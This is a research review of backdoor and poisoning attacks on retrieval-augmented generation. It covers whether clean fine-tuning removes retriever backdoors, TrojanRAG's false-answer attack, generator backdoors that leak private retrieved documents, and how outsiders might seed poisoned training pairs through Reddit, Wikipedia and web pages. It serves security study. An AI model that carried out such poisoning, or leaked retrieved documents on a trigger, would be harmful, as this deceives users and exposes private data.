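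### Why clean data may leave a backdoor in place

Training on clean data corrects a mistake only if the mistake affects the loss. If no clean query contains the trigger, the backdoor never causes an error during training, and no training pair moves a triggered query back towards the correct passage.

Most clean pairs also have little weight, because the retriever has already learned them. At τ = 0.01, which Xu and colleagues used for their clean fine-tuning, a positive that scores only 0.05 higher than a single negative has a weight of 0.007. Common optimisers enlarge small gradients, so the retriever still changes, but the loss does very little to direct those changes at the backdoor.

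Clean training can still affect the backdoor indirectly, because triggered and ordinary queries pass through the same weights. Let L_b be the loss on triggered queries with the attacker's passages as positives, and g_b its gradient with respect to the model's weights. Let g_c be the gradient of the loss on clean data and η the learning rate. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of one clean training step as

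L_b after the step ≈ L_b before the step − η (g_b · g_c)

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the dot product is negative, L_b rises and the backdoor gets weaker. If they are at right angles, the step has almost no effect on the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues planted ordinary backdoors in three language models and found opposing gradients in all three, and clean fine-tuning did weaken those backdoors. Xu and colleagues don't report how the gradients align in their retriever. The approximation is also reliable only for a small step, since the gradients can change direction over thousands of steps.

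### What could remove it

If the trigger is an ordinary word, some clean queries will contain it, and training on them can correct the backdoor directly. When the backdoor causes the retriever to rank these clean pairs wrongly, they get a large weight, as the poisoned pairs did during the attack. For example, if the backdoor has moved a clean query containing "author" so far that its correct passage scores 0.2 below a negative, the pair has a weight of 0.98 at τ = 0.05, compared with 0.0003 when the correct passage leads by 0.4.

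However, this correction may stop too early. The pull toward the right passage fades once that passage outranks the negatives in the batch, which seldom include the attacker's passage. The attacker's passage could therefore still rank first in the full collection when the training loss is close to zero. Developers could avoid this by using the backdoored retriever to find hard negatives. It should return the attacker's passage for a triggered query, and training would then push the query away from that passage. This is a conjecture, and the method works only if the developer's clean queries contain the trigger and the attacker's passage is in the collection that supplies the negatives.

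A higher learning rate changes the weights more at each step, so it is more likely to disturb both the backdoor and the retriever's normal abilities. Souly and colleagues found that the learning rate strongly affected how many poisoned examples were needed to plant a backdoor in a language model. The learning rate may matter as much for removing a backdoor.

Rebuilding the index is unlikely to help by itself. In Clop and Teglia's design, the backdoor is entirely in the query encoder, and re-encoding the passages with the same frozen passage encoder would produce the same vectors. Switching to a different passage encoder would break ordinary search too, unless the developer also retrained the query encoder to match.

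Experiments on image–text models suggest what might happen if a developer kept the backdoored query encoder and trained a new passage encoder to match it. Liang and colleagues froze backdoored image encoders and replaced the text side with a newly trained classifier. In one standard attack, BadNets, which uses a fixed patch as its trigger, the share of triggered ImageNet pictures assigned to the attacker's category fell from 97% to 0.19% with the new classifier. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, the share was 23% with the new classifier. The trigger could still cause errors without steering images to the attacker's category. On a dataset of house numbers, the new classifier was wrong on 87% of triggered images, compared with 41% of ordinary ones.

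### Clean fine-tuning of a backdoored retriever

Xu and colleagues ran their main test on an E5 retriever with the backdoor that hides useful evidence when a question contains "author". They fine-tuned it on 27,500 clean pairs from the data used to train Agentic-R's retriever, and evaluated it every 5 epochs up to 30. They re-encoded the whole Wikipedia collection with each version. The search agent then answered 1,000 HotpotQA and 1,000 TriviaQA questions, with and without the trigger, using at most five searches per question.

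They also tried pruning, which removes weights the model may not need for its normal work. They set the smallest 30% of the weights in the main layers to zero and kept them at zero during the same clean fine-tuning.

In the third defence, overwriting and unlearning, the defender plants a second backdoor whose trigger they know, then trains the retriever to give correct results for that trigger, hoping this also disrupts the unknown backdoor. In one version, the defender's trigger led to many different wrong documents, and in the other it always led to the same wrong document.

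For each defence and dataset, the table gives the F1 scores of the retriever version that scored highest on triggered questions, which is the best case for the defender.

| Retriever | HotpotQA, no trigger | HotpotQA, trigger | TriviaQA, no trigger | TriviaQA, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor that hides evidence | 53.99 | 25.62 | 72.35 | 46.71 |
| After clean fine-tuning | 55.51 | 25.46 | 70.62 | 47.50 |
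| After pruning and clean fine-tuning | 54.16 | 25.52 | 71.74 | 47.64 |
| Backdoor that repeats one document | 57.04 | 28.07 | 71.15 | 48.67 |
| After overwriting with many documents and unlearning | 53.64 | 27.54 | 70.64 | 47.72 |
| After overwriting with one document and unlearning | 55.96 | 25.99 | 70.99 | 47.97 |

After five epochs of fine-tuning on clean data, the retriever's HotpotQA score without the trigger returned to 55.51, the same as the original retriever's. With the trigger, the score was 25.46, slightly lower than before the fine-tuning. A developer who tested only questions without the trigger would see no sign of the backdoor.

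Longer training didn't help consistently. By the 30th epoch, the retriever had processed 825,000 clean examples, counting repeats, about 150 times the roughly 5,500 poisoned examples that created the backdoor. The largest improvement from clean fine-tuning, with or without pruning, was 0.9 points on TriviaQA, less than 4% of the gap to the original retriever's score.

This test is good evidence that the attack still worked, but it can't show whether the backdoor had weakened. On HotpotQA, the trigger lowers F1 by about 30 points, so if the agent had recovered its normal performance on a tenth of the triggered questions, F1 would have risen by about three points, which it didn't. But if the irrelevant passages still scored higher than the useful ones by a smaller margin, the top three results could have stayed the same, leaving F1 unchanged. Measuring that margin after each round of training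 would show whether the backdoor was close to failing.

### Why a few hundred corrections may not have been enough

The clean data in this test probably contained the trigger. If "author" is as common in the 27,500 pairs as in TriviaQA or MuSiQue, about 220 to 825 of them include it. Over 30 epochs, the retriever would have processed at least 6,600 such examples, more than the number of poisoned ones. If clean and poisoned pairs compete, as argued earlier, this should have weakened the backdoor considerably.

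The retriever may have already learned these pairs. The backdoor training also used 27,500 clean examples. If these were the same examples used in the clean fine-tuning, the retriever could have learned the correct passages for those "author" questions as exceptions, while the backdoor still worked on other questions. The pairs would then have had little influence on the clean fine-tuning. Alternatively, as described above, the right passage may score higher than the negatives in the batch but lower than other passages in the full collection.

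Repeating the test with new clean pairs that contain "author" would help to separate these explanations. If the backdoor then disappeared, it probably survived the original test because the data was familiar. This matters in practice because most developers fine-tune on data that the attacker didn't use.

The test also covered only one retriever, one trigger and one learning rate, 0.00002. The pruning removed small weights. Some other methods target parts of the network that clean inputs rarely activate, and they might work better.

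### Removing one backdoor without removing the other

The scores before overwriting and unlearning match those of the retriever that keeps returning the page on Pavia Cathedral. The table therefore can't be used to compare these two defences directly with the other two, or to tell whether clean fine-tuning alone would remove the cathedral backdoor.

Overwriting planted the defender's own backdoor and unlearning removed it, as planned. In a check on 512 training pairs, the version with a single target document ranked that document first for every query with the defender's trigger after overwriting, and for none after unlearning. But the original backdoor remained. Xu and colleagues tested the retriever after two, five and ten epochs of unlearning, and F1 on triggered queries was lower than before treatment each time.

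This failure is a little odd, because a much shorter version of the same procedure did improve the answers when Xu and colleagues used it as the attacker's extra training before release. On HotpotQA, it raised the cathedral backdoor's triggered F1 from 26.3 to as much as 33.8. The defender's version penalized large weights much more heavily, which may have damaged the retriever in general. Xu and colleagues also note that the method was designed for image classifiers, and they leave an effective version for retrieval to future work. Their result is therefore weak evidence against the whole approach.

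When F1 rose to 33.8, the cathedral still appeared in the results for 99% of the triggered questions. The agent probably did better because useful passages had returned to the other two places. A backdoor can therefore remain even when answers improve, so a developer should also check which documents the retriever returns.

### Earlier claims about persistence

Cheng and colleagues chose rare strings such as "cf" as triggers in TrojanRAG partly to stop clean fine-tuning from removing the backdoor. If a string never appears in clean queries, training on them can't directly correct the retriever's response to it. Clean training could still weaken the backdoor by changing the weights it depends on. The main experiments vary the retriever, the language model and the number of retrieved passages, but none includes fine-tuning the backdoored retriever on clean data, so they don't test whether the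 backdoor survives it.

Cheng and colleagues also give persistence as a reason to attack the retriever. They argue that updates to a language model can erase a backdoor planted in it but don't affect one in the retriever. This is true when the developer replaces only the language model. Planting the backdoor in the retriever does not protect it when the developer updates the retriever itself, which is the case that matters here.

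*Apple of Sodom* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to testing the idea. They planted backdoors in models that turn sentences into vectors, using contrastive training like that of a dense retriever. Their targeted attack moved triggered sentences to a chosen vector with a success rate of 97.7%, and they describe the backdoor as resistant to fine-tuning for later tasks. This makes persistence in a retriever more plausible, but fine-tuning for those tasks may weaken the backdoor less than retrieval training would, because retrieval training directly changes how close queries and passages are to each other.

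### Other kinds of models usually lose more

Three recent papers measured how much of an ordinary backdoor remains after clean fine-tuning. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to refuse to answer when a prompt about a film review contained a string of rare tokens, then fine-tuned them on clean examples of the same task. Zhan and colleagues backdoored models that work as software agents so that a comment in the code made them send out secret credentials, then fine-tuned them on records of successfully completed tasks. Liang and colleagues poisoned 1,500 of the 500,000 image–caption pairs used to train a CLIP model, then fine-tuned it on clean pairs.

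| Study and model | Trigger | Success before clean fine-tuning | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Rare tokens | 100% | 70% |
| Cui and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rare tokens | 46% | 0% |
| Cui and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | Rare tokens | 87% | 4% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 3B model | Code comment | 100% | 8% |
| Zhan and colleagues, 7B model | Code comment | 100% | 20% |
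| Zhan and colleagues, 30B model | Code comment | 100% | 7% |
| Liang and colleagues, CLIP | Patch on the image | 97% | 65% |
| Liang and colleagues, CLIP | Faint pattern over the image | 99.6% | 58% |
| Liang and colleagues, CLIP | Slight warping of the image | 98% | 32% |

After further training, the backdoors in the table kept between 0% and 70% of their original success rate. All three teams also built backdoors designed to last, and these survived much better. The figures are therefore a guide to ordinary poisoning, not an upper limit on how well a backdoor can survive.

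The type of clean training matters too. CleanCLIP, a form of fine-tuning designed to remove backdoors, cut the patch attack's success rate on CLIP from 97% to 17%. After CleanCLIP training on a standard set of captioned photographs, the same attack put its target first in only 0.4% of triggered image–text searches. Liang and colleagues don't give the search results before the clean training, though, so the attack may never have worked well for search.

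Further training after fine-tuning may have little effect on the backdoor. After fine-tuning their agents, Zhan and colleagues trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. The backdoor's success rate fell from 8% to 7% in the smallest model, stayed at 20% in the middle one and rose from 7% to 8% in the largest. Each rate comes from 100 test prompts, so these changes are too small to distinguish from chance. When the trigger came at the first possible point in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, but this could also be chance.

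Zhan and colleagues' results also support the idea that training on familiar data does less to remove a backdoor. They trained the 7B model for another 3,100 steps on data it had already processed, and the success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. It was still 16% after up to 800 more steps on the same data. When they instead switched to new data for 3,100 steps, it fell to 2%. The comparison isn't clean, because the run on new data was longer and used data from tasks the agent had failed to complete. But the difference between familiar and new data could explain why Xu and colleagues' retriever recovered so little.

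In an earlier version of the experiment, 40% of the 7B model's backdoor and 49% of the 3B model's survived fine-tuning, compared with 20% and 8% in the main results. In that version, the attacker's data for planting the backdoor and the developer's data for clean fine-tuning could come from the same tasks. This might explain the difference, although the two datasets shared only two complete records.

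Other differences could make retriever backdoors last longer. Zhan and colleagues' agent has to write an exact command, so a small change to the model can make the attack fail. A retriever that hides evidence can return almost any irrelevant passage. Xu and colleagues also controlled the backdoor training and poisoned 9.1% of the data, so their backdoor may have started with a large margin. An outsider with a few hundred pairs in someone else's training set would probably create a weaker one.

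### Later training stages, new domains and adapters

None of these experiments covers the case that matters most for an outsider, in which poisoned pairs enter an early training stage and a full-scale later stage follows. The second stage that Zhang and colleagues describe for Qwen3 Embedding has about 12 million selected pairs. A single pass through them would include about 15 times as many clean examples as Xu and colleagues' longest run, and nearly all would be new to the retriever. Far more clean pairs would also contain an ordinary trigger word, about 96,000 for "author" if it were as common as in TriviaQA. A backdoor with a common trigger seems unlikely to survive this unchanged, while one with a rare trigger would be affected only indirectly, as training on other text changes the retriever's weights.

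Fine-tuning a retriever on a new domain could either preserve a backdoor or weaken it. A company that fine-tunes a general retriever on legal documents may leave the backdoor intact because none of its queries contain the trigger, but it may also change the weights more than further training on familiar text would. After their first round of clean fine-tuning, Cui and colleagues trained the language models on mathematics and programming, mixed with some clean film reviews. The ordinary backdoor in Llama-3.2-1B fell from 4% to 2%, which is little evidence of what the new domain did, because the first round had already removed most of the backdoor.

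One of their backdoors designed to last still worked every time after the first round. Training on mathematics and programming alone then cut its success rate to 67%, but adding the clean film reviews kept it at 100%. The reviews also helped the model keep its accuracy on the original task. Methods that stop a model from forgetting useful skills may therefore also help preserve a backdoor.

Many developers train adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and leave the original model unchanged. This could preserve a backdoor better than full fine-tuning, because the weights that contain it don't change. Cui and colleagues found that freezing part of the model kept the same long-lasting backdoor at 100%. But an adapter can change the vectors that the retriever produces, which might move triggered queries away from the attacker's passage. A simple test would be to repeat Xu and colleagues'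 experiment with an adapter in place of full fine-tuning.

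## Attacks on the retriever and the generator together

A backdoored retriever determines which passages the generator receives, but the generator still writes the answer. An attacker who wants to control the answer may therefore try to influence both models. Several papers call their attacks joint or coordinated, but the attacks put the poison in different places.

Some attackers poison only the retriever and write passages that an ordinary generator is likely to follow. Clop and Teglia planted instructions, and Cheng and colleagues used false but plausible passages in TrojanRAG. Other attackers poison only the generator. A combined attack would poison the training of both models. Replacing the retriever would remove TrojanRAG's backdoor but would not fix a poisoned generator, so a developer needs to know which model an attack has changed.

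The word "joint" does not always mean that the attacker has poisoned both the retriever and the generator. Cheng and colleagues use it for several backdoors trained into one retriever. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, use "joint fine-tuning" to mean training a generator on public questions together with its owner's documents.

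### Both steps have to work

An attack that relies on a planted passage can fail because the retriever doesn't return the passage or because the generator ignores it. The chance of success is therefore

P(success) = P(passage retrieved) × P(generator follows it, given retrieval)

Suppose a clean retriever returns the planted passage for 40% of the target queries, and a clean generator follows it half the time. The attack then succeeds on 20% of the queries. Poisoning only the retriever, so that it returns the passage 98% of the time, would raise this to 49%. Poisoning only the generator, so that it always follows the passage, would raise it to 40%. Poisoning both would raise it to 98%. The two improvements multiply, so a combined attack gains most when both rates start low. Poisoning a part whose rate is already close to 100% adds almost nothing.

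Jiao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Trust Embodied Agents?*, measured a case that fits the formula. They fine-tuned three language models to make driving decisions, with a backdoor that caused a dangerous action when a retrieved passage contained certain words. The retriever was ordinary. On nuScenes, a dataset of recorded traffic scenes, the attack succeeded 35.5% of the time overall and 100% of the time when the retriever had returned the planted passage, so the retriever must have returned it in 35.5% of cases. Both rates were identical for all three models, as one would expect if the attack failed only when the planted passage wasn't retrieved.

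In a driving simulator called HighwayEnv, the same attack succeeded 95.2% to 100% of the time. The planted passage for HighwayEnv described a rare scene, a red Mazda with its hazard lights on, while the one for nuScenes described a grey rubbish bin. An attacker who hasn't poisoned the retriever can thus make it more likely to return the planted passage by choosing an unusual target, but the attack then works only in unusual situations, a restriction that poisoning the retriever might remove.

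The retrieval rate and the rate at which the generator follows inserted instructions have to be measured on the same system, because multiplying rates from different papers could give a badly wrong estimate of the attack's overall success. In Clop and Teglia's separate test of inserted instructions, Vicuna never followed more than 27% of them, yet their complete system with Vicuna reached 90% in one setting.

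The formula also leaves out apparent successes that don't involve the passage. If an attack counts as successful whenever the answer contains the word "China", some answers will count by chance. Testing a clean system shows how often this happens. In TrojanRAG, it happened surprisingly often with one of the generators.

### How TrojanRAG works

Cheng and colleagues released TrojanRAG in May 2024. In this attack, the attacker publishes a retriever and a database of passages as an add-on that gives a language model newer knowledge. A user downloads both and connects them to a language model. The attacker needs no access to that model, and its weights stay frozen. TrojanRAG is therefore a retriever backdoor with a poisoned database, although the paper presents it as a way to backdoor language models.

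Rare-string triggers such as "cf" are meant for an attacker who types the query and then spreads the false answer or uses it to corrupt statistics. Other triggers are ordinary phrases such as "Can you tell me?", chosen so that users will set off the backdoor by accident. The second scenario is more worrying, because an attacker who only wants a false statement to publish could write one without a backdoor.

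A triggered "who" question is meant to produce the answer "Jordan", a "where" question "China" and a "when" question "2024". GPT-4 wrote five short passages to support each false answer, usually producing suitable ones within two or three rounds. In an example about the next Olympic Games, one passage says China stepped in after the original host withdrew. The victim's language model has no backdoor, so the passages must be convincing enough to affect its answer on their own.

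Cheng and colleagues also used GPT-4 to condense each question, answer and set of passages into a subject, a relationship and an object, such as "China", "hold" and "Olympic Games". They call these short statements a knowledge graph and use them as extra positive examples in training, which improved retrieval for both poisoned and clean queries. Their algorithm also creates statements for the clean training queries, using the correct answers, so some of the retriever's good performance on normal questions may come from extra training data that an ordinary clean retriever wouldn't have.

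Cheng and colleagues used random irrelevant passages as negatives in the contrastive training. They want each link between a trigger and a false answer to occupy its own part of the vector space, so that the links don't interfere. They call this orthogonal optimisation and offer a proof that it works. The proof assumes that every loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), which is not true of neural networks. It also assumes that each update is at right angles to the gradients of the other tasks, which the training procedure doesn't enforce.

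The plots of the query vectors are better evidence. Queries with different triggers form separate clusters, away from the clean queries. However, the rare strings appear three times in each triggered query, and that alone might produce separate clusters in an unpoisoned retriever.

Another of their results suggests that the links are not very specific. Triggers also worked on questions assigned to other triggers, and so did triggers outside the original set. Cheng and colleagues consider this a strength because the attacker can choose new triggers later. But if a trigger works without having been used in training, the retriever may be responding largely to the question itself, and the database already contains five passages written for that question.

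### What the attack achieved

The table gives results on Natural Questions. The first three columns of figures show how often the response to a target question contained the attacker's false answer. The last three show how often the response to a normal question contained the correct answer. Cheng and colleagues call both measures exact match, although the response only has to include the expected string.

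| Generator | False answer, clean system | False answer, rare strings | False answer, phrase | Right answer, clean system | Right answer, rare-string backdoor | Right answer, phrase backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5.0% | 90.0% | 89.0% | 42.0% | 39.3% | 43.8% |
| LLaMA-2 | 1.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 40.8% | 36.8% | 41.5% |
| ChatGLM | 57.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 43.5% | 40.4% | 45.7% |
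| Gemma | 2.5% | 76.5% | 86.0% | 50.5% | 49.4% | 44.3% |

The attack raised Vicuna's rate of false answers from 5.0% to 90.0%. The ordinary phrase worked about as well as the rare strings, so someone could plausibly activate the backdoor by accident.

With ChatGLM, the clean system already gave the attacker's answer 57.0% of the time, so the attack added only 26.5 points. The 57.0% figure is hard to reconcile with Cheng and colleagues' statement that the clean system rarely raises false alarms. ChatGLM's clean rate was at most 10% on the three other question sets, so the higher figure may be an error or a quirk of how that test was scored.

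A more serious problem is that the clean system had neither the poisoned retriever nor the planted passages, so the 85-point gap for Vicuna reflects their combined effect. GPT-4 wrote the passages to fit the target questions, and a clean retriever might have returned many of them anyway. A run with a clean retriever and the poisoned database would show how much the training poison adds. Without that run, the experiment shows that the combined attack works but is weak evidence that the backdoor is responsible.

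The attack was less reliable on HotpotQA, whose harder questions require information from more than one page. Vicuna gave the false answer to these questions 75.0% of the time with rare strings and 60.9% with the phrase. The attack was most reliable on film reviews, where rare strings led Vicuna to label 98.7% of the target reviews as positive.

Attack success also rose at first as the system retrieved more passages and then fell, probably because the database has only five false passages for each target question, so a longer list brings in genuine ones. The second probability in the formula accounts for this effect, since the generator can receive the false passages and still answer correctly if enough other passages contradict them.

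Asking the language model to reason step by step didn't help, since all the evidence supported the wrong conclusion. With rare strings, Vicuna's rate of false answers rose from 90.0% to 96.5%, and LLaMA-2's from 89.5% to 93.5%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were also vulnerable. All four models are now several generations old.

The side effects were mostly small. On Natural Questions, the rare-string backdoor lowered accuracy on normal questions by one to four points. With the phrase version, the change ranged from a gain of about two points to a loss of six. The largest loss was 11 points, when ChatGLM classified film reviews with the rare-string retriever. A developer testing that combination would probably notice the drop, but most of the other changes would look like ordinary variation.

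Cheng and colleagues also tried to make language models produce biased or harmful text. In those tests, they poisoned half of the training queries. For harmful requests, the corpus held 2,475,000 planted passages and 990,000 clean ones, so about 71% of it was poisoned. When the attacker used the trigger, GPT-4 judged 29% to 92% of the answers harmful. This shows that some models readily repeat harmful material from their context. It is weak evidence about hidden backdoors, because anyone who looked through such a database would quickly notice the harmful passages.

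The victim receives the database from the attacker, so they can inspect it. Cheng and colleagues suggest looking for unusual clusters of passages before connecting the database to a language model. This seems sensible because their triggered queries cluster tightly, but they didn't test it.

### Generators that leak what they read

A poisoned generator allows attacks that require no planted passage. In a paper first posted in November 2024, Peng and colleagues trained generators to reproduce the retrieved documents whenever a question contained a trigger word. The attacker supplies a small part of the generator's fine-tuning data and does not tamper with the retriever or the documents. Later, as a user of the finished system, the attacker asks about a topic, adds the trigger and receives the private documents that the retriever found.

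The researchers poisoned 5% of the fine-tuning data for three open models. They connected the models to a medical collection that included 23.9 million PubMed articles and retrieved three documents per question. An attack counted as successful if the answer reproduced at least one of the three documents.

| Generator | MedQA | MMLU | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4% | 98.6% | 98.8% | 30.6% | 81.6% |
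| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.6% | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.9% | 96.7% |
| Gemma-2B | 94.2% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 89.8% | 94.1% |

The one low result, for Llama on PubMedQA, can't be due to the dataset alone, since the other two models leaked reliably on it.

Peng and colleagues drew 10,000 fine-tuning examples for two of the datasets, so a 5% poisoning rate meant about 500 poisoned examples. At 3%, the lowest rate they tested, Llama still leaked on 97.6% of MedQA questions. Its accuracy on normal questions was 51.2%, compared with 52.8% for the clean model, and at higher poisoning rates it was slightly above 52.8%.

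Some generators leak their context without any backdoor. With the original Llama model, the best of three simple requests to repeat the context succeeded 59% to 73% of the time, but with Gemma, none of them succeeded more than 1% of the time. The backdoor therefore mattered most for the generator that was hardest to hijack by other means, much as the formula implies for planted passages.

The backdoor also made Gemma easier to hijack without the trigger. On MedMCQA, the three requests succeeded at most 1% of the time with the original model and 16% to 19% of the time with the backdoored one. Peng and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples strengthened the model's general tendency to repeat the context. A developer who routinely tested a new generator with such requests might notice the change.

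Each successful question reveals at most three documents. Copying all 23.9 million PubMed articles this way would take about eight million questions, even if no document came up twice. The attack is more dangerous when the attacker knows what to ask about, such as a particular patient or a company's unreleased product.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *RAGLeak*, reported a similar attack on collections of medical conversations, company emails and program code. Their attacker fine-tunes the generator, with 40% of the examples poisoned, and publishes it. They count a leak as successful if the recovered text scores above 0.5 against the retrieved documents on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of two texts matches in the same order. The figures in brackets are for a generator without a backdoor.

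| Generator | Medical conversations | Company emails | Program code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 100% (0%) | 73% (0%) | 87% (44%) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95% (0%) | 61% (0%) | 88% (43%) |
| Ministral-3-3B | 91% (1%) | 58% (0%) | 86% (40%) |

Code that does the same job tends to look alike, so a clean model's answer can resemble a retrieved example closely enough to pass the threshold without copying it. The high clean rates for code therefore don't mean that clean models leak private programs 40% of the time. The backdoor's own effect on code is closer to 45 percentage points than to 87.

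The poisoning rate is far higher than the 5% that Peng and colleagues used. The attack gained most of its strength by a rate of 20% to 40%, and higher rates tended to hurt performance on normal questions. Only an attacker who trains the model could plausibly poison so much of the training data. The backdoor lasted fairly well through further fine-tuning on clean data, with success rates still between 54% and 100%.

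Chen and colleagues also checked whether their trigger, a smiling-face emoji, affected the retriever. For 80.5% to 86.4% of the queries, the retriever returned the same three documents with or without the emoji. In most other cases, only one document changed. The leak therefore comes from the generator. The emoji's small effect on retrieval also makes the attack more precise, because the attacker's question still controls which documents are retrieved.

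A retriever backdoor needs the opposite, because its trigger has to change the results. To activate both models with one trigger, an attacker would have to choose something that moves the query's vector, and a topic or an ordinary word might do this better than an emoji.

### No known attack on the training of both

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) divides training-time backdoors in RAG systems into those in the retriever and those in the generator, with TrojanRAG and the attack on driving decisions as examples. Neither this survey nor Xu and colleagues' survey of 135 studies published up to April 2026 describes a backdoor attack that poisons both, or a training-data attack on a system whose retriever and generator are trained together. Studies of such attacks may exist outside the literature these surveys cover.

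The nearest published case leaves the weights of both models unchanged. *PR-Attack* (Jiao, Wang and Yang, 2025) plants one passage for each target question and also supplies the prompt that the victim uses with the language model. Part of this prompt consists of learned numbers instead of words. The generator is meant to give the attacker's answer when the prompt contains the trigger and the right answer otherwise. In the paper's example, the system normally answers that an earthquake was caused by the movement of tectonic plates, but during a crisis the attacker turns on the trigger and the answer changes to nuclear testing.

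The attack is written as two nested problems, which match the two steps in the product formula. The outer problem is to adjust the prompt and the planted passages so that the generator gives the answers the attacker wants, both with and without the trigger. The inner problem limits the generator to passages the retriever would return, so a persuasive passage is useless if it ranks too low. The attack does coordinate the two steps, but it covers only questions the attacker has listed in advance, and the victim has to adopt a prompt from the attacker.

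Attackers can coordinate attacks on the retriever and the generator through planted text alone. Tran and colleagues describe two attacks, Phantom and AgentPoison, that optimise passages so that unmodified retrievers return them for triggered queries and unmodified generators then act on them. Both attacks assume access to the weights of the retriever and the generator. Joint-GCG also optimises passages for retrieval and generation together, without poisoning training data.

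### What poisoning both could add

Poisoning the generator as well as the retriever would most clearly help an attacker when a clean generator doesn't reliably follow planted passages. With Llama-3, Clop and Teglia's poisoned retriever already succeeded almost every time, so a poisoned generator could have added little. With Vicuna and ten long documents, the planted document always ranked first, but the attack succeeded only 17% of the time. A generator trained to follow that document could in principle have raised this to 100%. The best commercial models now follow very few planted instructions, so a poisoned retriever alone would rarely make them obey one. It could still mislead them with false information or hide useful evidence, since neither requires the model to follow an instruction.

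An attacker could also train the generator to follow only passages that carry a certain mark. The passages planted by Jiao, Xie and colleagues looked harmless and were factually correct apart from the added trigger words, so a developer checking them for false statements would find none. An unpoisoned generator would treat them as ordinary text. A poisoned retriever could make such passages come up more often than they did in the nuScenes experiments, where the rate was only 35.5%.

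Even with a marked passage, an ordinary question could accidentally expose the backdoor, because the generator would follow the passage whenever the retriever returned it. To prevent this, the generator would have to require a trigger in the question as well. If the retriever wrongly returned the passage for 2% of ordinary questions, and the generator wrongly followed it on 1% of those, the backdoor would activate on only 0.02% of ordinary questions, or one in 5,000. But Peng and colleagues' results suggest that generators don't learn such conditions cleanly, since their backdoored Gemma became more likely to leak without the trigger.

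An attacker who controls the generator may not need to attack the retriever as well. Jiao, Xie and colleagues also trained generators to react to trigger words in the query itself, and this succeeded 100% of the time on both driving datasets without any retrieval. A planted passage adds flexibility, because the attacker can change the target later without retraining the generator. This advantage does not apply to stealing documents, because a clean retriever can already find them from the attacker's question.

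The main drawback of these attacks is that the victim has to adopt two poisoned models. If one developer in ten would use the attacker's retriever and one in ten the attacker's generator, and the two choices were independent, only one in a hundred would use both. An attacker could improve these odds by publishing the models together, as TrojanRAG does with its retriever and database, but developers often choose the two models separately. They also replace generators frequently, which would disable an attack that relied on both models but not a backdoor in the retriever alone.

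Testing whether coordination is worth this effort would need all four combinations of a clean or poisoned retriever with a clean or poisoned generator, using the same planted passages in each. Reporting how often the planted passages were retrieved, and how often the generator then followed them, would show where any gain came from. TrojanRAG does not include one of these combinations, a clean retriever and a clean generator with the planted passages.

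### Systems trained end to end

A single set of poisoned examples might affect both models if they learn together. In one common design, the training data contains only questions and answers, and the system learns which passages are useful by seeing which ones make the right answer more likely. The probability of answer y to query q is a sum over the retrieved passages d:

P(y | q) = Σ P(d | q) × P(y | q, d)

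Here P(d | q) is a softmax over the retriever's scores, and P(y | q, d) comes from the generator. Training lowers −log P(y | q), whose derivative with respect to the score of passage d is P(d | q) − w, where w is the share of P(y | q) that comes from d. Training therefore raises the score of a passage when w is greater than P(d | q).

Suppose an attacker adds a triggered question with a false answer to the training data, and a planted passage that supports this answer has a retrieval probability of 0.1. The generator gives the false answer a probability of 0.8 with that passage and 0.01 with any other. The planted passage then contributes 0.08 of a total of 0.089, so w is about 0.9. Training would strongly raise the passage's score, even though the attacker never paired the question with the passage. The same example would also train the generator to give the false answer.

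This effect could undermine itself if the generator learned to give the false answer whenever it saw the trigger, whatever the passage. Every passage would then make that answer equally likely, so each passage's w would equal its retrieval probability, the derivative would be zero, and the retriever would learn nothing more from the example. The attacker might end up with a backdoor only in the generator. The planted passage also has to be among the retrieved ones from the start, or training won't directly raise its score. All of this follows from the formula and still needs to be tested by experiment.

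## How outsiders could reach retriever training data

In the experiments so far, researchers added the poisoned examples to the training data themselves. An outsider would have to get them in through the sources that developers already use. Getting some in looks fairly easy, because developers collect hundreds of millions of training pairs from forums, web pages and encyclopedias that anyone can write for, but getting in enough of the right kind is harder because developers filter the data and often use only part of it.

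The best evidence on access comes from a 2023 study of image datasets and Wikipedia. It found that an outsider could have changed a small share of several widely used datasets for very little money. But the study didn't involve retrievers, and it found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack.

### Where the pairs come from

E5, one of the retrievers that Xu and colleagues backdoored, is a useful example because its developers list their data sources. In *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) automatically collected about 1.3 billion text pairs and kept about 270 million. No human labelled these pairs, because each source already contains texts that belong together, such as a title and the passage below it.

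| Source | Query | Passage | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | Title or abstract | Abstract, or the title or abstract of a cited paper | 90 million |
| Web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive | Page title | Passage from the page | 69 million |
| Reddit | Post | Comment | 60 million |
| Wikipedia | Article name and section title | Passage from the section | 24 million |
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites | Question | Answer | 19 million |
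| News and other sources | Mixed | Mixed | 9 million |

Web pages, Reddit, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange supply 172 million of these pairs, almost two thirds, and nearly anyone can publish on all four. But the Reddit data runs from 2018 to August 2022 and the web pages come mainly from one 2022 crawl, so an attacker had to have poisoned text online by then.

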